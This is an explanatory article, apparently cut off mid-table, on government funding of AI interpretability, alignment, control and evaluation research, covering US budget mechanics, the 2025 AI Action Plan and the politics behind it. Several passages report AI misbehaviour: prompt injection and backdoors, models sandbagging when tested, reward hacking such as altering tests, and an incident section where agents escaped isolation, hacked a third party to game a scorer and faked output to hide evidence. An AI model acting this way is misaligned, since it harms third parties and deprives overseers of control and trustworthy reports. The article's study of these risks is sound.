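# Public funding for AI interpretability, alignment and evaluation research

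## The research being funded and how public money reaches it

Governments fund research into why AI models behave as they do (interpretability), how to make them behave as people intend (alignment), and what they can do (evaluation). The money goes to university groups, companies, non-profit laboratories and civil servants.

Governments fund this research whether they want strict rules for AI or hardly any. The Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists headings on both removing "onerous regulation" and investing in interpretability, control and robustness. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) traces the strategy to a presidential order of January 2025 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. By June 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation (NSF)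 had announced AI Forge, a programme on interpretability, control and robustness.

A government can fund this research while opposing regulation without much contradiction, because regulation binds companies, whereas a research grant leaves them free to ignore the results. Programme titles rarely make clear what the money is meant to achieve. A grant for understanding AI models might help prevent a disaster or help a firm sell software that makes fewer mistakes, and most titles would fit either purpose.

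### Five kinds of research

Interpretability is research on working out why a model behaves as it does. If a bank's model refuses a loan, a researcher might trace the computation inside the model, or might change one entry on the application at a time and see when the decision flips. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for university teams that want to join the programme, covers both approaches. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term only for understanding a model's inner workings. Budgets are best read with the wider meaning in mind, since an agency that funds "interpretability" may be paying for either approach.

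Alignment researchers try to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. If a company rewards its helpline chatbot for short conversations, the chatbot may learn to get rid of difficult customers. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the developer rewarded a stand-in for the real goal. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

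AI control consists of methods for limiting, monitoring and correcting a model even if it is not aligned. For example, an AI office assistant might be allowed to draft payments but need a person's approval to send a large one. Requiring approval for every small action would slow such systems badly, so DARPA wants research on checks that grow stricter as the stakes rise. DARPA also uses "control" more broadly, for techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intent. This broader sense includes much of alignment, and the guide lists goal misspecification under control.

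Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working as intended when someone tries to manipulate it. An assistant that books hotels may read a web page containing a hidden instruction to pass on the customer's card details. Bengio and colleagues explain that such attacks are hard to stop because the harmful instruction arrives in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. Attackers can also slip manipulated files into the training data, which may give the model a Trojan, or backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

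Evaluation science studies how to measure what AI systems can do and how they behave, and when to trust the measurements. Leading models pass medical examinations, yet in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Passing the examination therefore does not show that a model's advice is safe for patients. DARPA similarly says that the fixed tests used for AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves) do not credibly predict performance in the field, and that a capable agent may learn that it is being tested and behave accordingly. The other four kinds of research depend on solving this problem, because without trustworthy measurements nobody can tell whether a new control method or alignment technique has worked.

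### Three routes to catastrophe

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Some researchers fear far worse outcomes, including human extinction. There are three usual accounts of how AI could cause harm on a large scale.

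One is misuse, where a person or group that wants to cause mass harm gets help from a model that they could not have got otherwise. California's law lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

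Another is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Bengio and colleagues say it requires three conditions: the systems have the abilities needed to undermine human control, they have a tendency to use those abilities that way, and people have deployed them where they can do harm. The research fields match these conditions fairly well. Evaluation can show whether the abilities exist. Alignment aims to reduce the tendency, and interpretability may reveal it. Control addresses deployment by restricting what a system can reach and what it may do without permission.

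The remaining route is the failure of critical systems, such as power grids, payment networks or hospitals, because an AI model they depend on goes wrong. This can happen without harmful intent from people or the model. An accidental error that blacked out a region seems to fall outside California's list, which covers help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and models that evade control. The danger grows when many organisations build on the same model, since a fault in it may then appear in all their systems at once. Preventing this kind of catastrophe is also the closest to ordinary product quality work, which makes the purpose of a grant hardest to judge here.

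### The funders

Four American agencies matter most. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk military research. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) describes DARPA's mission as innovation through "preventing technological surprise". IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does similar work for the intelligence agencies. NSF supports basic research outside medicine and was the largest federal funder of university computer science in 2024. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the government's measurement and standards agency. It houses CAISI, the testing centre for advanced AI models, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute.

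In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and funds outside research on their risks. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also British, funds ambitious research and is modelled on DARPA. The European Commission funds AI research mainly through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024, supports research on the risks of advanced AI.

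### From a budget request to a laboratory

The American process is the easiest to follow because Congress publishes most of the steps. It begins with the president's budget request, which has no legal force and is one Congress often disregards. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration asked to cut $325 million from NIST. The House subcommittee in charge instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported.

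Congress then passes an appropriation, which *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023) describes as legal authority for an agency to take on financial obligations and make payments from the Treasury. No money has been paid out at this point. The fiscal year starts on October 1, and if the bills are late, Congress can pass a stopgap law to keep agencies running. The 2026 bill that covers NIST and NSF became law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funds (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

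The text of that law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's research account a single sum, with no line for AI. The AI figures are in an explanatory statement that accompanies the law. The passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million for the testing centre.

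| NIST money for fiscal 2026 | Amount | Where Congress put it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $1,847.1 million | The law |
| Research account | $1,249.2 million | The law |
| Local projects within that account | $405.3 million | The law, which refers to a table in the statement |
| Laboratory programmes | $843.9 million | What remains of the research account |
| AI research and measurement | At least $55 million | The explanatory statement |
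| Testing centre (CAISSI) | Up to $10 million | The explanatory statement |

These statements, and the committee reports that precede them, are called report language. They do not bind an agency as a statute does, although Aherne notes that Congress generally expects agencies to comply. Agencies have good reason to comply because the committees that write the instructions also write their next budgets. Congress can make part of a statement binding by referring to it in the law itself, and in 2026 it did so for the local projects that members had requested for their districts, but not for AI. "No less than" sets a minimum, but "up to" sets only a maximum, so on a literal reading NIST could have given the testing centre nothing extra and still followed the instruction.

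NIST's research account grew by $392 million between 2025 and 2026, but local projects took more than the whole increase, so funding for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to budget slides from NIST (2026). For 2027, the administration has asked to cut NIST's total budget by more than half while raising funding for its AI work from $56 million to $73 million and the testing centre's budget to $27 million, according to figures in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Congress may again choose a different total, but later slides from NIST (2026) show that the House's first version of the 2027 bill would give the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested.

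Budget requests can be a misleading guide to what NSF receives. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan argued that the administration was giving the foundation sweeping new duties in AI while gutting it. That fairly described what the administration wanted, but Congress refused the deep cuts to the science agencies and gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026. The administration has since requested $4 billion for 2027, so the dispute continues.

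An agency can spend its appropriation in several ways. A grant supports a project that the researchers have largely designed. With a contract, the agency buys specified work and can usually demand changes or stop paying if the work falls short. A prize pays only those who reach a stated result, so competitors bear the risk of failure. Agencies also spend money on their own staff, and the 2027 request for NIST's AI work includes 34 new positions. Sometimes an agency uses an intermediary. When NSF announced AI Forge, it said a nonprofit would administer the forum through which universities, companies and agencies are to fund and manage the projects.

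Signing the grant or contract creates the obligation, but the payment, which budget officials call an outlay, may come much later. NIST's research money stays available "until expended", so some of the 2026 appropriation could reach a laboratory years from now. Spending in 2026 would therefore include payments on both new and old awards, and may not match that year's appropriation.

Press announcements are also hard to interpret because they tend to give the largest defensible number. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee mentions an NSF competition for automated laboratories worth "up to" $100 million, which doesn't commit NSF to spending that much. It also describes a project to build open AI models for science with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chip company NVIDIA. A headline figure of $152 million would be accurate, but only about half of it would be public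 money.

Other governments divide the steps differently. In Britain, Parliament votes money to whole departments, and the department responsible for the AI Security Institute decides the institute's share. The European Commission works within a seven-year EU budget and invites proposals in rounds, so the first payment can come years after a political promise. In each case, announced, budgeted and paid sums are different quantities, and adding them together gives a total that means very little.

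### From explainable AI to the Action Plan

Governments were paying for this kind of research well before chatbots brought it to public attention. DARPA began a programme on explainable AI in 2017, when a typical problem was working out why an image classifier had mistaken one object for another. Two years later it announced another on defending models against deceptive inputs, and IARPA started a programme on detecting Trojans. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed eight strategies from earlier federal plans, including making AI systems safe and secure and measuring them through standards and benchmarks. Most of the document is about trustworthiness in a broad sense, which includes fairness and privacy as well as reliability.

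The emphasis changed in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration singled out risks from the most capable models, such as misuse and problems of control. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes around the same time, and Canada followed a year later. The institutes had a narrower job than the research programmes of the 2010s. They were to develop tests for the most advanced models and run them, often before release.

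The Trump administration renamed the American institute in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title but keeping its testing work. The centre's new instructions covered risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The Action Plan, with its funding for interpretability, control and robustness, came out in July.

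## Why policy documents that favour fast AI development fund this research

The Trump administration wrote the Action Plan to speed up the development and use of AI. Most of it concerns deregulation, data centres, chip factories and exports, and the podcast host Nathan Labenz called it "a broadly accelerationist document" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. The plan also recommends research on interpretability, control and robustness. The drafters expected the government to make fuller use of AI in dangerous work once people could predict what it would do, a reason that has little to do with preventing disasters.

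### What the plan recommends

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived in AGORA) makes its case for this research under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It says that engineers understand in outline how large language models (the kind behind chatbots) work, but often cannot explain a particular output. According to the plan, this makes the models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence, national security or other work where lives are at stake. It adds that with breakthroughs, the United States could use AI more fully in national security. The section gives no other reasons and does not mention deception or loss of control.

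The plan makes three recommendations. DARPA should lead a technology development programme with NSF and CAISI, the testing centre at NIST; this became AI Forge. The government's next AI research strategy should prioritise interpretability, control and robustness. The Pentagon, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, NSF, CAISI and universities should organise a hackathon where academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security holes. None of the three recommendations includes alignment research. The word "alignment" appears elsewhere in the plan, in a passage about testing whether Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points.

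The plan justifies funding evaluation on grounds of performance and reliability, especially in regulated industries. It recommends that NIST publish guidance so that agencies can run their own tests, and that NIST work with NSF, the Department of Energy and other science agencies on the science of measurement. It also recommends that CAISI bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year, and that the Department of Energy and NSF invest in testbeds where researchers can try out new AI systems for farming, transport or healthcare and "translate them to the market".

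The plan discusses catastrophic risks separately, in its part on international security. That part warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it asks CAISI to test for them. The plan does not connect these risks to interpretability research. The paragraph behind AI Forge gives a reason to make AI dependable for soldiers, but no reason to study how a model might help someone make a pathogen.

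The plan only recommends actions, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* pointed out. Dean Ball, the White House adviser who drafted it, explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that it contained no "shalls", and that he had looked for steps agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets. An article from the American Enterprise Institute (2025), a centre-right think tank, noted that roughly a third of the actions had no lead agency and that it was unclear whether any new money would follow. NSF's first response, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, promised research institutes, testbeds and computing resources in the name of competitiveness, security and jobs, but did not mention interpretability.

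### The adoption argument and the safety argument

The case for public money needs four premises:

1. Nobody can fully explain why an advanced model produces a particular output.
2. This keeps AI out of high-stakes work where it would be valuable.
3. Research can fix the problem soon enough to matter.
4. Companies will not do enough of this research by themselves.

If all four premises are true, the government has a good reason to pay for the research. This is the adoption argument: governments should fund the research because people and agencies will not use AI in high-stakes work until it is predictable. The Action Plan states the premise about explanation outright. It states the premise about high-stakes work more softly, saying that unpredictability makes such uses "challenging". Its mention of breakthroughs implies that research can succeed, but it gives no reason to think that companies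 would do too little of it.

Someone who fears a catastrophe can make almost the same argument, replacing only the premise about high-stakes work with the premise that a model nobody can explain may be hiding dangerous behaviour. The American Enterprise Institute's article argues this, warning that people who don't understand models cannot anticipate when one might deceive its users or cause harm. It adds that the evidence of deception and scheming comes from researchers who are not "AI doomers".

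The reasons groups give do not always follow their politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the research in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* because defence and intelligence agencies cannot accept unpredictable systems. That is close to the adoption argument, while the centre-right think tank gave the safety argument.

The two arguments place different demands on the research, even where the wording is the same. For someone who wants hospitals to use more AI, "soon enough to matter" is a loose deadline, since a method developed in fifteen years would still be useful. Someone worried about a deceptive model needs the method before such a model exists.

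### How well the premises hold up

Few people dispute that advanced models are hard to explain, and the problem may be getting worse. The American Enterprise Institute's article cites a warning from researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that training models for results without requiring readable reasoning pushes them towards shortcuts people cannot follow.

It is less clear that people need explanations to make predictions. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI evaluations to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. If that comparison is sound, better testing could make high-stakes uses possible without any progress on interpretability. But unlike a medicine, an AI agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, as DARPA has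 warned. Testers would then need another way to find out what the agent does when nobody is testing it.

The claim that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work is the weakest of the four. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank concerned with the security risks of advanced AI, noted in the institute's collection of reactions to the Action Plan that the Pentagon had already announced contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic for their most advanced systems, potentially for high-stakes uses. The plan does not make adoption conditional on progress in interpretability. It calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry, "aggressive" adoption by the armed forces, and access to leading models for every federal employee whose work could benefit. It attributes slow adoption in fields such as healthcare partly to distrust and lack of understanding, but also to complicated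 regulation and the absence of clear standards, neither of which any interpretability method would fix.

The claim that opacity limits how organisations use a model is easier to defend than the claim that it prevents adoption. A hospital might buy a model to summarise patients' notes but refuse to let it set doses because its workings are opaque. Such limits are enough to justify some research, but the benefit is hard to measure because organisations rarely record the uses they decided against.

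Fast adoption also weakens one of the two arguments and strengthens the other. If agencies will buy AI that nobody can explain, research is less necessary to persuade them but more necessary to find out whether the systems they have bought are dangerous.

The plan offers no schedule and no evidence that breakthroughs are close. DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge about eleven months after the plan came out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* reports that many heads of AI companies and independent researchers think AI could equal or surpass people at most kinds of work within a decade. The research may therefore not succeed in time, but funding it can still be reasonable because a partial success might be valuable and the sums are small compared with what a serious failure could cost.

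The remaining claim is that companies will do too little of this research. The leading laboratories do fund interpretability work, and some of it has a market. Goodfire, for example, is a start-up that develops interpretability methods and has partnered with biomedical organisations. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, co-signed a comment for the plan's drafters (Bau and McGrath, in *AI Action Plan RFI*). Companies have good reason to pay for research that makes their own products better or easier to sell.

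That reason is weak for at least three kinds of work. One is research that benefits everybody. If a laboratory pays to find a general method for detecting hidden behaviour and publishes it, its rivals can use the method for free. If the laboratory keeps it secret, the rivals' models stay as opaque as before. Either way, the laboratory pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan from the defence think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Ruby Scanlon made the general point that public money pays for long, uncertain research that private investors avoid.

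Commercial laboratories have little reason to study how their models would behave on a battlefield unless the armed forces ask them to. DARPA says AI Forge will complement commercial work by concentrating on needs particular to national security. The Pentagon could also use its purchasing power, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federal buyers give priority to interpretable AI. That would shift some of the research cost to companies, but it would help only once there were interpretable systems to buy.

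The remaining gap is independent checking. A developer can commission tests of its own model, but it then chooses the tester and may withhold bad results. CAISI's tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found serious security weaknesses, had no obvious customer. DeepSeek had little reason to pay for them, and buyers might not have trusted the same findings from an American competitor.

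So the argument for public funding is weak where the research would improve a company's own product, and fairly strong for methods that everyone could use, military problems and independent tests. DARPA's stated aims cover both kinds of research. It wants to make these research directions less risky to pursue so that AI companies will invest in them, which could draw the programme towards problems with commercial promise.

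### Who backed the funding, and in what words

On April 21, 2026, a coalition wrote to the House of Representatives asking for more money for NIST, including its work on interpretability, testing and evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, which went to four members who lead the House's work on appropriations: Republicans Tom Cole and Hal Rogers and Democrats Rosa DeLauro and Grace Meng. No member of Congress signed it, so it is not evidence of the recipients' views.

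The 26 signatory organisations included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, which work on the dangers of advanced AI, as well as the software company Workday, two technology trade associations, Carnegie Mellon University and the centre-left think tank Third Way. They argued for the money mainly on grounds of competition. Funding NIST was critical to "maintaining the United States' edge", they wrote, and would support the Action Plan and the administration's other priorities. They also mentioned protecting the public from harm, in the same sentence as building trust "to foster continued innovation".

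Earlier versions of the letter had a slightly different tone. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) used the phrase "responsible AI innovation" to announce the April 2024 version, which had more than 80 signatories. In 2025, the coalition asked for money "to safeguard and promote AI", according to a copy published by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). The 2026 signatories put the country's technological edge first. They may have adapted their wording to a new administration, so the change is weak evidence that their views had changed.

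Appropriations are better evidence of Congress's views than the letter is. The Democratic representative Valerie Foushee noted in a separate letter that members of both parties rejected the administration's 2026 budget request, which included a deep cut to NIST. Support for evaluation also predates the plan. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, the plan matches many recommendations, including those on evaluation, from an earlier House report on AI that the Democrat Ted Lieu helped to lead.

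Republicans can give quite different reasons for their support. In June 2026, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. He praised the centre as a trusted resource for American companies and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms", and asked the administration to let it keep publishing where possible. A safety campaigner might make the same request so that outsiders could learn about dangerous American models, but Budd did not give that reason.

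### An incompletely theorized agreement

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this sort of arrangement an "incompletely theorized agreement". People settle on a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper principles behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, because they care about stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein argues that the losers in such an agreement also lose less, because nobody has rejected their deepest beliefs.

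Research funding suits this kind of agreement unusually well. A safety rule imposes costs on particular companies, which then have a reason to fight it and demand a full justification. Taxpayers share the cost of a research programme, and nobody has to pay to comply with it. Funding is also easy to divide. An agency can fund one project on hidden behaviour and another on reducing mistakes, while a law either requires a company to test its model or does not.

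Ball seems to have understood this. In the Statecraft interview, he advised policy entrepreneurs to find ideas that get "different people rowing in the same direction" and to look for unusual mixtures of coalitions. He cleared the plan with agencies in a similar way, sending each only the parts that concerned it. They received the whole document at the last minute, but he never asked them to approve the rest. NSF could therefore agree to a programme on interpretability without taking a position on deregulation.

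Ball's own reasons were broader than those in the text. On the 80,000 Hours podcast with Rob Wiblin, he called himself a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist who still worried that AI could harm human welfare. According to Wiblin's summary, Ball put the chance that AI would far exceed human ability within 20 years at 80–90%, but he did not regard rogue AI as the main concern.

Sunstein distinguishes agreements on a particular result from agreements on a broad principle whose application remains open. A decision to fund "interpretability", unlike a decision to pay for one specified experiment, is closer to an agreement on a principle, because supporters can agree on the word and still want different experiments. Sunstein gives a similar example from administrative law, where legislators have agreed that regulation should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety" and left officials to work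 out what that means. An entry in Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) cautions that such agreements can conceal large disagreements about particular cases. In AI research, programme managers and grant reviewers settle those cases, and most of them had no part in the original agreement.

### Where the agreement could break

The idea had entered AI policy before the Action Plan. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed it as a way for people worried about AI's present harms to work with people worried about its long-term risks. They also warned that nobody knows in advance where such an agreement will break, that it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy, and that the agreed principle may be too vague to lead to concrete action.

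Supporters of this research would disagree about the value of some results. Suppose a university team finds a way to halve the errors of a model that plans military supply routes, but the method cannot reveal whether the model is deceiving its operators. Supporters who want wider adoption would call this a success and ask for more. Those who fear deception would see no progress on their main concern, and might think the result had made things worse because commanders would now trust the model with more.

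Now suppose another team discovers that the same model reports false stock levels whenever accurate ones would lead its operators to replace it. Both supporters would be glad to know, because no commander wants false reports. If engineers could fix the flaw in a week, the supporters would still agree. If a fix would take two years and a rival army was already using a similar system, they would disagree about what to do, even though the research had succeeded. One would want to delay deployment, and the other might prefer to deploy the model under supervision and accept the risk.

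The dispute over CAISI in 2026 came fairly close to this. Budd and the administration both supported testing advanced models and paying for the tests, but they disagreed about who should see the results. An executive order of June 2 set up a classified process for measuring the models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd accepted the security reasons but wanted CAISI's work published as far as possible.

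### Two objections to the funding

Free-market critics of public funding argue that companies already fund this research, so a grant may pay for work that would have happened anyway, or draw scarce researchers away from firms that know better which problems matter. The share of funded work that would not have happened without public money is called its additionality. If it is low, taxpayers are mostly subsidising rich companies. Ball is close to this view, since he favours private initiatives in AI safety and standards, along with technical defences, over heavy regulation. But he also put a public research programme in the plan, so he seems to object to rules rather than research. (He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reported.) The free-market objection is strongest against research on ordinary product quality and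 much weaker against independent testing, which a company cannot provide for itself.

Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that research money may replace stronger measures. A politician who has voted for an interpretability programme can say that the government is dealing with the problem and postpone regulation until the research produces results. The Action Plan gives some grounds for this worry, because it pairs research with a recommendation to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the three executive orders released with the plan covered only the parts that promote AI development, not its security measures. Her colleague Oscar Delaney found the plan weak on transparency from American developers and suggested legal protection for whistleblowers.

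Research money probably did not displace regulation in this case. The administration had cancelled the previous government's AI order in January 2025, six months before the plan appeared, so it would probably have opposed new rules with or without a research programme. The risk of displacement is greater where a legislature is close to passing stricter rules and can fund research instead. Advocates can also accept the money without giving up their other demands, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did when it praised the research and criticised the penalty for states. They have good reason to keep making those demands, because a DARPA grant does not oblige any company to disclose what its unreleased models can do.

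## How a catastrophic-risk problem differs from a reliability problem

Both objections depend on what kind of problem a grant addresses. Solving a reliability problem mainly makes AI products work more dependably in ordinary use, while solving a catastrophic-risk problem would lower the chance of very large or irreversible harm. Bengio and colleagues similarly discuss unreliable output and loss of control separately, though they class both as malfunctions. Many research problems are borderline, and four questions help to classify them.

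### Four questions

1. Would ordinary testing expose the failure?
2. Does the model, or an adversary, work to hide it?
3. Could a single occurrence be very large or irreversible?
4. Would a customer pay to fix it?

For a typical reliability problem the answers are yes, no, no and yes. For a typical catastrophic-risk problem they are the reverse.

Ordinary testing means running a model on a sample of the work it will do and counting the mistakes. A fault that appears once in a hundred uses will almost certainly turn up in a thousand trials. A fault that appears once in a million uses has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials, though a popular model may produce it every day. Testing is even less informative when failures don't occur at random. An attacker looks for inputs that the testers missed, and a model that behaves well only when observed could pass any number of trials.

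Organisations usually improve by making mistakes, such as sending a wrong invoice, and correcting them. They can't rely on this when a single failure could be as large as the release of a pathogen, which nobody can reverse. Customers pay to avoid their own losses and are less interested in losses to strangers. Their willingness to pay is a rough guide to additionality, since companies would probably do the profitable work without a grant.

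Only the question about size follows directly from the definition of a catastrophic-risk problem. The other questions help show whether normal product development would deal with the problem. For example, an ordinary software error in a system that balances a power grid could black out a region. Fixing the error would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but public money might add little because engineers know how to test for such errors and grid operators will pay to avoid them.

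| Failure | Would ordinary testing expose it? | Does anyone hide it? | Could one occurrence be very large? | Would a customer pay? | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | Usually | No | Rarely | Yes | Reliability |
| Poor calibration (being too sure or not sure enough) | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | Reliability |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules) | Partly | Yes, the attacker | Yes, if the model can help with weapons | For some | Mixed |
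| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Often | Sometimes | Yes, if an agent has wide access | Usually | Mixed |
| Hidden goals | No | Yes, the model | Yes | Rarely | Catastrophic risk |
| Failure to oversee systems more able than their overseers | No | Possibly | Yes | Partly | Mixed, mostly catastrophic risk |
| Models noticing that they are being tested | Rarely | Possibly | Yes, if a dangerous model passes | Rarely | Catastrophic risk |

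These answers depend on where people use the model. A hallucinated drug dose can kill a patient, and a hallucinated sensor reading in a power station might do much more harm. But in both cases nobody is trying to hide the error, and the hospital or power company has good reason to look for it.

A model that notices when it is being tested is dangerous because its results become misleading. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Scores can also be misleadingly high. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. A regulator who relied on either set of scores could approve a dangerous model.

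### The mixed cases

A customer's interest in preventing jailbreaks depends on what the attacker wants. A shop will pay to stop people tricking its chatbot into swearing or giving away discounts. It has much less reason to pay for research that would stop a stranger getting help with a nerve agent from the same model, because the victims would be other people. The same defence might serve both purposes, but one that stops 99% of attempts could satisfy the shop and still be inadequate against someone who can try a thousand times.

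Overseeing more able AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight, is also both a reliability problem and a catastrophic-risk problem. If an AI system writes a program too complicated for its human reviewers to follow, the buyer would pay for a way to check that the program works, and the same method might reveal a deliberately planted weakness. Critics reply that work on scalable oversight is partly capability research, because developers will need feedback better than human feedback to keep improving their models. They also argue that lie detectors or anomaly detectors could serve some of the same purposes.

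Reward hacking often starts as a nuisance. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. A coding agent might alter a test so that a faulty program passes. Customers notice this and want it fixed. Reward hacking is harder to detect when a person is the judge. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right but did not make the answers more accurate.

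### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

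The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents looked for ways to cheat, and most soon had correct answers that way. They had read about the test online and reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject an answer obtained by cheating.

Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the board over a week and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason these agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. But OpenAI's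 version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

A simple count of correct answers would have recorded the cheating as success, so someone had to look at what the agents were doing. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The agents also tried to hide evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked output, although the examples they saw were trial runs and easy to notice. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

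The damage was limited. OpenAI reported that its customers' data was unaffected and that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. But the agents had gained extensive access to another company's systems, and similar access to a hospital network could have been far more harmful. Customer complaints could not have prevented the incident, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

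The incident is weak evidence about how often released products would do this. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, and the agents' task was to break into software. The company later found that its usual product instructions and software setup could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less common. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards, and nearly all their data came from July 7–13. Still, the incident is good evidence that reward hacking can become a security event without a hidden long-term goal. The agents were trying to get a better score, and some had enough skill and persistence to attack a third party to get one.

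### What safety benchmarks measure

Developers can make the two kinds of problem look alike by presenting a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks allow this by checking whether a model's safety score depends mostly on its general capabilities.

They first needed a single measure of capability. They put the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling each column to the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the grid, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. If B is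 the grid and PC₁ the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, the weighted sum of its results.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they have no overall tendency to rise or fall together, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

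| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, used to measure alignment | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
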